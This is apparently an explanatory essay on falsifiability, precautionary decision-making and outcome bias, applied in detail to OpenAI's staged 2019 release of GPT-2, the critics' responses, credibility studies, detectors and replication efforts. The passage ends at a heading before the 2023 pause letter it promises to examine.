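# Were the withholding of GPT-2 and the 2023 AI pause letter falsifiable warnings?

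## How a call for caution differs from a prediction

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a language model (a program that produces text after training on a very large amount of it). In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Critics have since called both false alarms, and some count both as failed predictions. Others reply that neither was a prediction. This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what counts as a prediction, and the second question is easier to settle first.

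### Forecasts, precautionary calls and embedded claims

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, or has a stated probability of happening, by a stated time. A precautionary call is a decision or request to hold back because harm is possible, without claiming that harm is likely. An engineer who tells a council that a bridge will fail before the end of March, or has a 10% chance of failing by then, has made a forecast. If she instead asks the council to close the bridge until somebody has examined the cables, she has made a precautionary call. A request is neither true nor false, so nothing that happens to the bridge in March can refute it. The request may still be unwise, but showing that requires weighing the risk of leaving the bridge open against the drawbacks of closing it.

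Most such requests still rest on facts. The engineer may add that rust has eaten through a third of the thickness of two cables. This is an embedded claim, a factual statement that a precautionary call contains or relies on and that anyone can check separately from the call. A technician could test it with a gauge tomorrow. If the cables turn out to be sound, the engineer's reason for closing the bridge is gone, even though no one yet knows whether the bridge will stand. If the bridge does stand all winter, that won't show that the cables are free of rust.

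A statement is falsifiable if we can name in advance an observation that would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, made this the mark of a scientific theory. His model case was Einstein's prediction that stars seen close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. If photographs of the 1919 eclipse had shown no such shift, they would have refuted the theory. Astrologers, he argued, escaped refutation by making prophecies so vague that hardly any event could contradict them, which he called a "soothsayer's trick".

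Many warnings take the form "harm is possible", which is hard to falsify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the difficulty with the standard example "unicorns exist", which nobody can definitively show to be false because failing to find a unicorn in one place leaves every other place open. Likewise, ten years without any known misuse would not contradict "someone could misuse this program". The warning becomes falsifiable when the speaker adds detail, for instance that police will trace at least one fraud to the program by the end of next year.

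Karl Popper required that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. A critic who decides afterwards that a warning was really about the end of the world breaks this rule, as does a defender who decides afterwards that it was only about spam. Even when a test is fixed in advance, people can still disagree about whether the observation took place. Popper compared settling that question to a jury's verdict, which rests on evidence and rules but is still a decision that a later court can revise.

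### When a small risk justifies acting

A precautionary call can be right even if the harm is unlikely. Meteorologists have used a simple rule for such cases since the 1950s. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the harm costs 100, and the precaution prevents the whole loss. Acting always costs 1, while doing nothing costs 100*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of harm. Acting therefore costs less on average whenever that probability exceeds 1%.

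That figure is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. It equals the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, a guide to using weather forecasts, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, and advise acting when the forecast probability is above 10%. Thresholds are often much lower. An office that can keep its car parks clear of snow for $4,000 in overtime, and that would lose $1 million by closing, should pay the overtime whenever the chance of heavy snow is above 0.4%.

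If the risk in the 1-against-100 example is 5%, somebody who always acts loses 100 units over 100 such occasions, while somebody who never acts suffers the harm about five times and loses 500. Acting is plainly right, even though on about 95 of the 100 occasions no harm was coming and the precaution prevented nothing. If a false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not occur in the period the warning covered, the person who always acts issues about 95 of them without making a mistake. Better forecasting of the same kind would not remove them, because a harm with a true risk of 5% fails to occur 19 times out of 20.

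Opponents of a precaution can also use the rule. If the measure prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 2%. If it also costs 10 units instead of 1, the threshold is 20%. At a 5% risk, the right choice is then to do nothing, and a call for the measure would be a mistake when made, whatever happened later. Two people may therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about a pause or a delay, because one of them thinks it would cost more or achieve less.

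False alarms can also do damage by making people less likely to act on later warnings. In the original example, the average loss per occasion from a 5% warning is 1 unit if everyone acts and 5 if nobody does. If half the audience acts, it is 3, because half lose 1 and the others lose 5 on average. So a warner has a reason to care about her record even when each warning was justified.

### Scoring a set of warnings

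If someone warns of a 5% risk and the harm doesn't happen, that is almost no evidence about whether 5% was correct. A collection of such warnings gives better evidence. If 20 independent warnings each carry a true risk of 5%, the chance that none comes true is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so that outcome is quite compatible with all 20 warnings being honest and accurate. If each warning had correctly put the risk at 50%, the same outcome would be close to impossible.

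| Risk stated in each warning | Chance that none of 20 comes true | Quiet warnings in a row before that chance drops below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 25% | 0.3% | 11 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 5 |

A record can also count against a claimed risk by containing too many harms. If the true risk were 5%, four or more harms among 20 warnings would occur less than 2% of the time, so such a record would suggest that the warnings had understated the risk. Strictly speaking, no record contradicts a probability, because even 20 harms in a row are possible at a 5% risk. But people can agree beforehand how improbable a record must be for them to give up the claim. The 5% cut-off in the last column is one such convention.

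Warnings count as separate tests only if they are independent. Twenty warnings about 20 different bridges are 20 tests, but if 20 engineers read the same inspection report and warn that one bridge is unsafe, their warnings are closer to one test. The same is true of 20 warnings about successive AI systems if they all rest on one theory of how such systems go wrong. Two warnings are too few in any case, because if each warned of a harm that had a 5% chance of happening, there would be about a 90% chance that neither harm happened.

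The calculation is impossible when the warner gives no number. "There is a risk that" covers both 0.1% and 40%, and a record that would discredit 40% is what one would expect at 0.1%. Without a number, nobody can compare the risk with the action threshold either. A person who asks for a costly measure presumably thinks that the risk exceeds the cost divided by the loss, but this gives only a minimum, which shrinks as the feared loss grows. If the harm would be 10,000 times as large as the cost of the precaution, a risk of 0.01% is enough to justify it, and it would take about 30,000 warnings without the harm occurring to make that figure implausible. Someone who fears a very large catastrophe can therefore be reasonable and still hold a view that no track record will ever test. In that case the argument has to rest on the claims embedded in the warning.

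### Judging decisions by their results

We can judge a decision ex ante, by what was known at the time, or ex post, by what happened afterwards. People who intend to do the first tend to end up doing the second, which psychologists call outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic evidence, from five experiments at the University of Pennsylvania.

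In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students read 15 short medical cases and rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still favored decisions with good outcomes.

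A later experiment with 40 people used gambles, and one of its cases is closer to a precaution. A man took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. The participants knew these odds and knew that he had no further information. On a scale from 30 to −30, they rated his choice 15.1 on average when they read that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when they read that it would have won. They rated his caution lower when it turned out to have been unnecessary, although he could not have known that when he chose.

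In the last experiment the bias favored the worse decision. Baron and Hershey told 111 students about a partner who draws cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card. In one version the partner draws first from a deck of unknown composition and then switches to an ordinary deck. Switching is a mistake after a win, because a red card suggests that the first deck is favorable, and the right choice after a loss. Yet of the 29 students who read that he had won both times, 13 became more willing to let him choose for them in future and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that he had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

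Samples of this size leave room for doubt, but a later study replicated the main result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, published their analysis plan and then repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, a wider gap than in 1988. Only 44 participants thought the outcome should not count, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Neither study included a version with no ending, so it is unclear how much success raises a rating and how much failure lowers it.

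Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Their participants had the exact probabilities, which people judging a laboratory or the signatories of a letter usually lack. If a warner gave no number and might have meant either 5% or 50%, the absence of harm favors the lower figure by nearly two to one (0.95 against 0.5). This is a modest reason to think that she exaggerated if she meant 50%, but no reason to think that a 5% warning was foolish.

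### Warnings that remove their own test

A forecast of rain can be tested however many people carry umbrellas, because umbrellas do not stop rain. But some precautions prevent the event they guard against. In the late twentieth century, many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read 00 as 1900 instead of 2000. Specialists warned that banks, power grids and other systems could fail at the turn of the millennium. Programmers spent years on repairs, governments spent billions of dollars, and 1 January 2000 passed without disaster. People then disagreed about whether the scare had been empty or the repairs had worked.

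The quiet night alone doesn't show whether the danger was real. Suppose there was a 90% chance of serious failures if nobody did anything, and the repairs removed the danger completely. A quiet night was then certain, just as it would have been if there had never been any danger, so it isn't evidence either way. Had everyone ignored the warning, a quiet night would have had a 10% chance if the danger was real and a 100% chance if it wasn't, so it would have been strong evidence against the danger. Anyone judging a warning therefore has to find out whether people acted on it before treating the calm that followed as evidence against it.

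Nobody can directly observe what would have happened if people had made the other choice, but they can look for cases that come close, such as computers that nobody repaired for the year-2000 bug. The year-2000 warning also contained a claim that engineers could test in advance, by setting the clock forward on a copy of a system and seeing whether it failed.

"It didn't happen because we warned you" is easy to say, and it can protect any warning from any result. Popper distinguished rescues of a theory that produce a new prediction, which could fail, from those that only make the theory safe from evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the first kind. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied. They proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it had to be, which led observers to Neptune in 1846.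 Somebody who credits a warning with preventing a harm ought likewise to say who changed course because of it, and what happened where nobody did.

### Questions to put to a warning

It makes sense to ask these questions of each sentence in a warning separately, because a single page may contain a forecast, a request and several embedded claims.

1. What did the author assert, as distinct from what the author asked for?
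2. By when? With no date, the statement can never become a false alarm in the strict sense, and time can never vindicate its critics either.
3. With what probability? "Could" and "may" give no figure to score or to set against an action threshold.
4. What would count against it, and did the author or anyone else say so beforehand? If people heeded the warning, the answer has to include something other than the absence of the harm.

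## What OpenAI said when it withheld GPT-2 in February 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a post by seven of its staff. GPT-2 was a program that predicted the next word, trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which was over ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

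OpenAI described GPT-2's failures as well as its successes. About half of the model's attempts were reasonable on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason, or wrote about fires burning under water.

Language researchers at the time usually published their trained models, but OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it.

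### The statements in the announcement

OpenAI's post contains a decision, factual claims, guesses about the future and a request to governments, and only some of these could turn out to be false.

| Claim | Type | What would refute it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications" | Precautionary call, plus a claim about motive | For the call, nothing. For the motive, evidence of a different one | None |
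| GPT-2's text can feel close to human quality for a page or more | Embedded claim | Readers who find unselected samples poor | None, but testable at once by anyone with the model |
| People could use such models for misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing | Statement of possibility | Only proof that the models cannot do these things | None |
| Technology is making fake content and disinformation cheaper | Embedded claim | Cost figures showing no saving | None |
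| The public will need to become more skeptical of online text | Forecast mixed with advice | Unclear, because "need" has no measure | None |
| Safety concerns about publishing "may grow over time" | Hedged forecast | Almost nothing | None |
| OpenAI is not sure that the decision is right, and regards it as an experiment | Admission of doubt | Evidence that OpenAI was in fact sure | None |
| Some other researchers are able to reproduce the model | Embedded claim | Repeated failure by capable groups | None |
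| Withholding limits who reproduces it first and gives the field more time for discussion | Embedded claim about the effect of the decision | Prompt publication of an equal model by someone else, or no discussion | None, though events would settle it within months |
| Governments should consider monitoring AI's effects and capabilities more systematically | Request | Nothing | None |
| OpenAI will publicly discuss the strategy again | Promise | Silence | Six months |

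Most people remember the announcement for its list of possible misuses. OpenAI introduced the list with the words "We can also imagine" and did not say who would misuse the model, how many fake articles they would produce, how likely misuse was or when it would happen, so an absence of misuse could not have refuted the list. OpenAI also allowed for applications that it could not yet anticipate, so a misuse missing from the list would not have counted against it either.

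Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, did give a date, though not in the post. He told MIT Technology Review, in *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), that if the technology matured, and he would "give it one or two years", people could use it for disinformation or propaganda. That comes close to a forecast that language models would be good enough for propaganda by February 2021. An experiment that year could have refuted it by showing that readers saw through the best models' output. An absence of propaganda would not have refuted it, because Clark said only that people could use the technology this way. His colleague David Luan was as guarded when he told Wired, in remarks that the World Economic Forum (2019) reprinted, that it "could be" that a malicious person would be able to produce high-quality fake news.

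Clark's remark also suggests that he was worried less about GPT-2 than about its successors, since he said the technology still needed a year or two to mature and that OpenAI was trying to get ahead of the problem. Similarly, the announcement described the work as possibly the "early beginnings" of concerns that would grow, and expressed the hope that the decision would serve as a case study. Years later, OpenAI and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the announcement and helped plan the release, disagreed about the reasoning behind the decision. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes it to a belief that AI would become powerful in one sudden jump, which made it sensible to practice on weak systems with "outsized caution". Brundage replied that the decision did not rest on such a belief at all (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI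 safety history*). The 2019 text supports Brundage, since it doesn't mention a jump, but it does show that practice for later systems was part of the purpose.

### How much time OpenAI expected to gain

Outsiders could, however, test the claim that withholding GPT-2 would buy time. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but it believed that withholding it would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field longer to discuss the consequences. If another group had published an equally capable model in March 2019, before any serious discussion, OpenAI would have been wrong. OpenAI did not say how much time it expected to gain, but others soon made estimates.

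Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. Howard had co-founded fast.ai, a research and teaching group, and helped develop some of the methods behind such models. The earlier GPT had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Amazon rented out servers with eight processors for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost a little over $50,000. He doubled this to allow for trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy a machine with eight processors for about $20,000. He concluded that another organization would probably need at least a couple of months to replicate the model.

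Other commentators also expected GPT-2 to be matched within months. The AI researcher Zachary Lipton called it a "science-as-usual step forward" that any of dozens of strong laboratories might produce in a month or two, according to TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown*. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI's decision, expected a working copy to be online within a few months. Their rough agreement on the delay is informative because they disagreed about whether OpenAI was right. It also made OpenAI's vague belief testable, since a copy within days, or none after several years, would have surprised all of them. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model.

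OpenAI's only statement with a deadline was its promise to discuss the strategy again, which its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* fulfilled in the month it was due. OpenAI had not promised to release anything, so in February nobody outside the company could say when, or whether, the full model would appear.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment but did not say beforehand what would show that withholding the model had been a mistake. It could have picked a measure, such as the number of outside groups working on detection by August or the date of the first public copy. Because OpenAI admitted its doubts, it can't fairly be accused of making a confident prediction that failed, but the decision can still be criticized as a poor choice under uncertainty.

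### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The announcement does not contain the word "dangerous". The best-known description of GPT-2, "too dangerous to release", seems to have begun as a headline on the same day. Alex Hern (2019) covered the decision for the Guardian on 14 February under the headline "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". The hosts of the podcast Practical AI remembered a Wired article in much the same words, so the Guardian may not have been alone.

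Other outlets repeated the journalist's paraphrase, and within nine months it had lost its qualification and was being presented as OpenAI's own statement. On 15 February the journalism site Nieman Lab put the phrase in quotation marks in its headline, *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019), which a reader could easily take to mean that OpenAI had said it. On the same day Harry Cockburn's article in the Independent, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), dropped the "may be". The article quotes OpenAI at some length on the quality of the samples, its concerns about deceptive language and what governments should do, but none of the quotations contains the phrase. In November, when OpenAI released the full model, the Verge's headline described a system that OpenAI "said was too dangerous to share", as recorded in Slashdot's *OpenAI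 Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*.

Somebody at OpenAI may have used the phrase in an interview, but it does not appear in the announcement, the May and August 2019 updates, OpenAI's later account of the decision, or what its staff told the journalists already mentioned. Clark sounded more tentative in the interview that BetaNews' *Fake news* quoted. He said that OpenAI needed to experiment to find out what such models could do, and that many people outside OpenAI were better at thinking of malicious uses.

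"May be too dangerous to release" is a fairly accurate paraphrase, because a laboratory that withholds a model for fear of misuse has decided, at least for the moment, that releasing it is not worth the risk. Dropping "may be", however, turns a precaution into a factual claim about the model. A release without disaster could refute that claim, but not OpenAI's actual statement that it had concerns and was not sure.

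The word "dangerous" also changed the harm readers had in mind. OpenAI had written about spam, impersonation and fake news, but one headline told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called the "too dangerous" headline "overwrought" and contrasted it with OpenAI's milder wording. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* blamed both OpenAI and the journalists. It added that the public probably still believed OpenAI had built a program too dangerous to release, because that was what people saw in their news feeds.

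### Was it a publicity stunt?

OpenAI wanted the press to cover the risk. On the day of the announcement, Clark, Brundage and their colleague Amanda Askell gave an interview to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which published it as *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. In a comparison much less alarming than the headlines that followed, Clark likened OpenAI to a manufacturer whose lawn mower sometimes drips a little oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not open their press campaign with the leak, he said, but OpenAI more or less had. Journalists thought that the harmful side of AI got too little coverage, and he hoped that giving them a story about it would lead to a better discussion.

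Many academics who worked on language were unimpressed. According to Howard, they thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to create hype. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* also reported complaints about self-promotion. Brundage replied that laboratories had withheld models before. He thought OpenAI's decision was new because the company openly gave possible misuse as its reason, in order to start a debate.

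Clark's comparison is decent evidence that OpenAI used the risk to attract coverage, but weak evidence that the concern was insincere, because someone who believes a risk deserves attention will also try to draw attention to it. Showing insincerity would take stronger evidence, such as an internal message in which staff dismissed the misuses while planning the press campaign. Ben Dickson's site TechTalks considered the warnings exaggerated but declined to accuse OpenAI of manufacturing hype, reasoning that a nonprofit was not selling the results.

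OpenAI's motive bears on only one row of the table. A prediction about how fast others will copy a model can be right or wrong whether or not the person making it wants publicity.

### The critics who doubted the danger

Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, objected in MIT Technology Review that people can easily write fake news without AI. TechTalks argued that the web already held far more false stories than anyone could read, so adding to them would change little, and that liars lacked a source people trusted. The Macedonian teenagers who ran profitable fake news sites around the 2016 American election succeeded, despite their poor English, because the sites looked like real publications. Somebody running thousands of false Twitter accounts would also need separate internet addresses and devices, sign-up dates spread over a year or so, and convincing conversations with real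 users, none of which a text generator would supply.

This argument is about how much GPT-2 would add to existing abuse, which OpenAI had not estimated. It is weaker for abuse whose main expense was writing the text. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Zelikman gave an example from the campaign to influence the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator. Somebody had flooded it with fake public comments against net neutrality, which were recognizable as fake because they followed nearly identical templates. GPT-2 could give each fake supporter a differently worded comment at almost no cost. He thought GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet" but could make it a much worse place.

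Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, argued there for releasing the model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He thought that OpenAI was right to worry about misuse, but that none of its samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. In the best-known sample, about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, the animals have first one horn and then four, and their discovery solves a mystery almost two centuries old. OpenAI had also picked the best of several attempts. Zhang then corrected his article because he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and he acknowledged that the right ones were much closer to the chosen stories. The correction weakens his complaint about selection, but the mistakes in the unicorn story remain.

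Zhang and Zelikman were partly judging different uses. GPT-2 often failed to stay consistent over a news article of several paragraphs, but a two-sentence comment needs little consistency. Zelikman also argued that people share fake news based on its headline anyway. An experiment in 2019 could have settled much of this by asking readers to identify the machine-written texts among short comments and among long articles.

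They also disagreed about whether public knowledge is a defense. Zhang argued that deceptive technologies, unlike destructive ones such as nuclear weapons, lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin's doctored photographs fooled a public that trusted photographs, but Photoshop, he said, had been available for about thirty years without great damage because everybody knew about it. Zelikman answered that people use pictures mainly to support what somebody has told them in words, so learning to distrust all text would do far more harm than learning to distrust pictures. People might have to give up anonymity online or talk only to those they already knew.

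Some evidence supported the academics' claim that GPT-2 was nothing special. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 17.48, against a previous best of 18.3. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The gain was small, although the earlier model had trained on this collection and GPT-2 had not. On LAMBADA, a test in which the right word depends on a long passage, perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2. Zelikman relied on the LAMBADA result because a writer of fake articles would want the long-range consistency it measures. He granted that the method was not new and that most of the gain came from more data and computing power. Howard thought this missed the point, since showing that something can be done is often the hardest step.

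### The critics who wanted evidence or a date

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether withholding GPT-2 was correct but objected to how OpenAI had justified it. OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, without "any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment". It had given the full model to a few journalists but not to independent researchers, who could have studied the risks and looked for remedies. As a result, outsiders could not properly test the factual claim behind the warning, that the text was good enough to deceive people. EFF also thought that OpenAI had neglected the harm of withholding the model, above all the example it set for private laboratories that already had commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI had not estimated either of the quantities needed for an action threshold, the harm from releasing the model and the harm from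 withholding it.

Clark later accepted much of the criticism about evidence. In issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2024) wrote that OpenAI had named the right misuses but had done too few experiments to justify each one. For example, it had listed impersonation without testing whether GPT-2 could impersonate anybody. He also came to suspect that withholding the model had provoked people who wanted to prove OpenAI wrong into copying it. If so, the decision may have had the opposite of the effect OpenAI claimed for it in the announcement.

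EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. EFF argued that nobody could fix the public's readiness to believe a fake article, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. It concluded that temporary secrecy would not reduce the risk, which would grow as powerful institutions built their own versions. Howard thought the comparison was apt because people rarely prepare for a threat until they have seen it, and a couple of months between the demonstration and the tool's release would give them a chance to do so.

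The value of the delay depended on what people would do during it. Zhang could accept a short delay if OpenAI named an end date. Zelikman said he would probably have favored a fixed delay too if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in a set number of months. He did not believe this, and he preferred that OpenAI simply withhold the model, perhaps lending it to nonprofit researchers under contract.

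Howard declined to say whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. He was sure that people would use it maliciously, which is a firmer prediction than any in OpenAI's list, though like OpenAI he gave no date. Releasing the model would bring that misuse sooner. But he most feared foreign governments trying to sway elections, and they could afford the $100,000 needed to train their own model. Withholding GPT-2 would mainly keep it from small groups that might use it to recognize and answer disinformation.

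## The staged release of 2019 as a test of OpenAI's concern

In May 2019, three months after withholding GPT-2, OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing successively larger versions of the model and checking their effects between steps. It published four versions in nine months. This gave OpenAI and its partners time to look for misuse, and others time to copy the model.

### Four versions in nine months

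| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Published its paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Published sample texts from all four sizes and gave selected partners the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Published partners' first findings and a standard agreement for sharing models |
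| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text, and further findings |

OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million, and articles from that year often use those figures.

When it released the second version, OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed:

- how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size of model
- how much work people still had to do to produce the text
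- how likely others were to copy and publish the model, and when
- evidence of actual use, along with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
- demonstrations that a misuse was feasible, such as a version of GPT-2 that wrote product reviews with a chosen star rating
- how much demand there was for beneficial uses
- advice from experts and other interested parties

OpenAI gave no figure for any of these, so nobody outside the company could have known in advance what would stop the next release. It did make a comparison that others could examine, judging the risk of misuse from the 355-million-parameter version to be "substantially lower" than from the full model. It also thought many groups could already train a model as good as the smaller one.

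In August OpenAI came closer to naming a test. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change the plan. Both were observable, but OpenAI did not say how much misuse, or how worrying a finding, would change the plan.

### How credible readers found the text

Four institutions were studying the models for OpenAI by then. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news articles, some from the New York Times and some by GPT-2. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. A person generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically picked some to show readers, imitating how a disinformation team would work.

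Kreps and McCain described the work in a Foreign Affairs article, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. It opens with a paragraph by GPT-2 about a company called Liberty Global Customs, which had supposedly stopped trading with North Korea under pressure from the Justice Department. In the paragraph, the news comes from Ted Lieu, a real congressman, who is described as chairman of a committee that does not exist. A reader who didn't check would have had little reason to doubt it.

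The result supports OpenAI's February claim that GPT-2's text could feel close to human quality, provided that a person selects the samples. The survey is weaker evidence about fully automatic fake news, because someone had to spend time discarding the bad samples.

The Cornell team also compared versions of GPT-2, using about 200 respondents for each, according to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). On average, readers rated the credibility of the 355-million version's text at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. In November OpenAI said the small gain from the 774-million version to the full model made it more inclined to release the full model. In August it had said the comparison with the New York Times made it more cautious, but it released the 774-million version in the same post.

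The small gain is weak evidence. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is plausible on such a scale, 200 readers per version would leave a margin of error of about 0.4 on the difference. The true gap between the two largest models could then be zero or nearly 0.6, almost as large as the gain from the step before. The result also depends on the baseline, since the full model scored 0.84 higher than the version OpenAI had published in May. If the only test is that each model be no more than a little riskier than the last, a developer can reach any size without asking whether the total increase in risk is acceptable.

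*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2022), which published the research in full, also reported that reading the generated text did little to change people's views on foreign policy. The study was not independent of OpenAI, since Brundage had co-written the February announcement. A false story can do harm without changing anybody's politics, for instance by ruining someone's reputation, but the February warning looks somewhat weaker as a worry about propaganda if readers believe the articles and keep their opinions.

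### Whether extremists could use it

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested a misuse of GPT-2 directly. Its researchers fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on specialized texts, for four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each position.

This confirmed that the misuse was possible, which is all OpenAI had claimed in February. It did not show that extremists wanted such a tool, and OpenAI's summary mentions no test of whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

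The Middlebury study was also the kind of partner finding that OpenAI had said could change its plans, and OpenAI announced it in the same post as the full release. Releasing the model may have been reasonable, since others could already fine-tune the copies in circulation. But the August condition committed OpenAI to so little that a critic could not have used the study to show that OpenAI had broken a promise to stop.

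### How well software could recognize the text

If software could reliably detect machine-written text, platforms could block it and misuse would matter less. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, another language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. It detected about 95% of the GPT-2 texts.

OpenAI thought this accuracy was too low for the program to be used alone, and had estimated in August that a working system might need 99.9% to 99.99%. If machines wrote 1% of a million comments on a platform, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time for both human and machine text would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written comments, but would also flag 49,500 written by people. Only about 16% of the flagged comments would be machine-written. That share would rise to 91% at 99.9% accuracy and to 99% at 99.99%.

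The 95% accuracy figure also came from favorable conditions. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the detector had trained on text generated with the same settings as the text it was checking. Text from larger models was harder to recognize, and fine-tuning a model lowered accuracy further. Middlebury's researchers generated synthetic propaganda and found that detectors had low accuracy on it, although the results could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it, because anyone could rewrite a text until it passed.

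These findings support the February warning because they ruled out one of the easier defenses. They also limit what OpenAI could learn by looking for misuse, since anyone searching the web for GPT-2's writing in 2019 had the same problem as the platforms.

### Who copied GPT-2

Several groups built similar systems in 2019 and decided separately how much to publish. These copies tested OpenAI's February claim that withholding the model would buy time.

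| Month in 2019 | Group | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software | Decided not to release a large GPT-2 |
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Announced Grover, a similar model, and kept its large versions back |
| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | Announced a full-size replica and published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million version |
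| August | AI21 Labs, a startup | Released only a 345-million version of its model, HAIM |
| August | Nvidia, the chip maker | Trained a GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University | Published a full-size replica, OpenGPT-2 |

Leahy, an undergraduate who had taught himself machine learning, estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, mostly in April and May. Google let him use its specialized processors for free, and the training run took about a week. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. An hour's conversation with OpenAI didn't change his mind, but he later decided against publishing, as *The Hacker Learns to Trust* describes. His replica was also weaker than the original.

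Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no experience of language modeling. Their replica appeared within days of OpenAI's August post, which had correctly stated that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size. The replica's perplexity scores were similar to GPT-2's on most test collections, despite its different training data. *OpenGPT-2* puts the value of the computing, which Google donated, at about $50,000. That matches Howard's February estimate for a single training run.

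Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that they had copied it as beginners. But this was possible by August only with donated computers and code adapted from Grover, which was not yet public when OpenAI made its decision. The replica did make OpenAI's secrecy about its training data largely pointless. They published their own version of the data, OpenWebText, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

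### How much time the delay bought, and for whom

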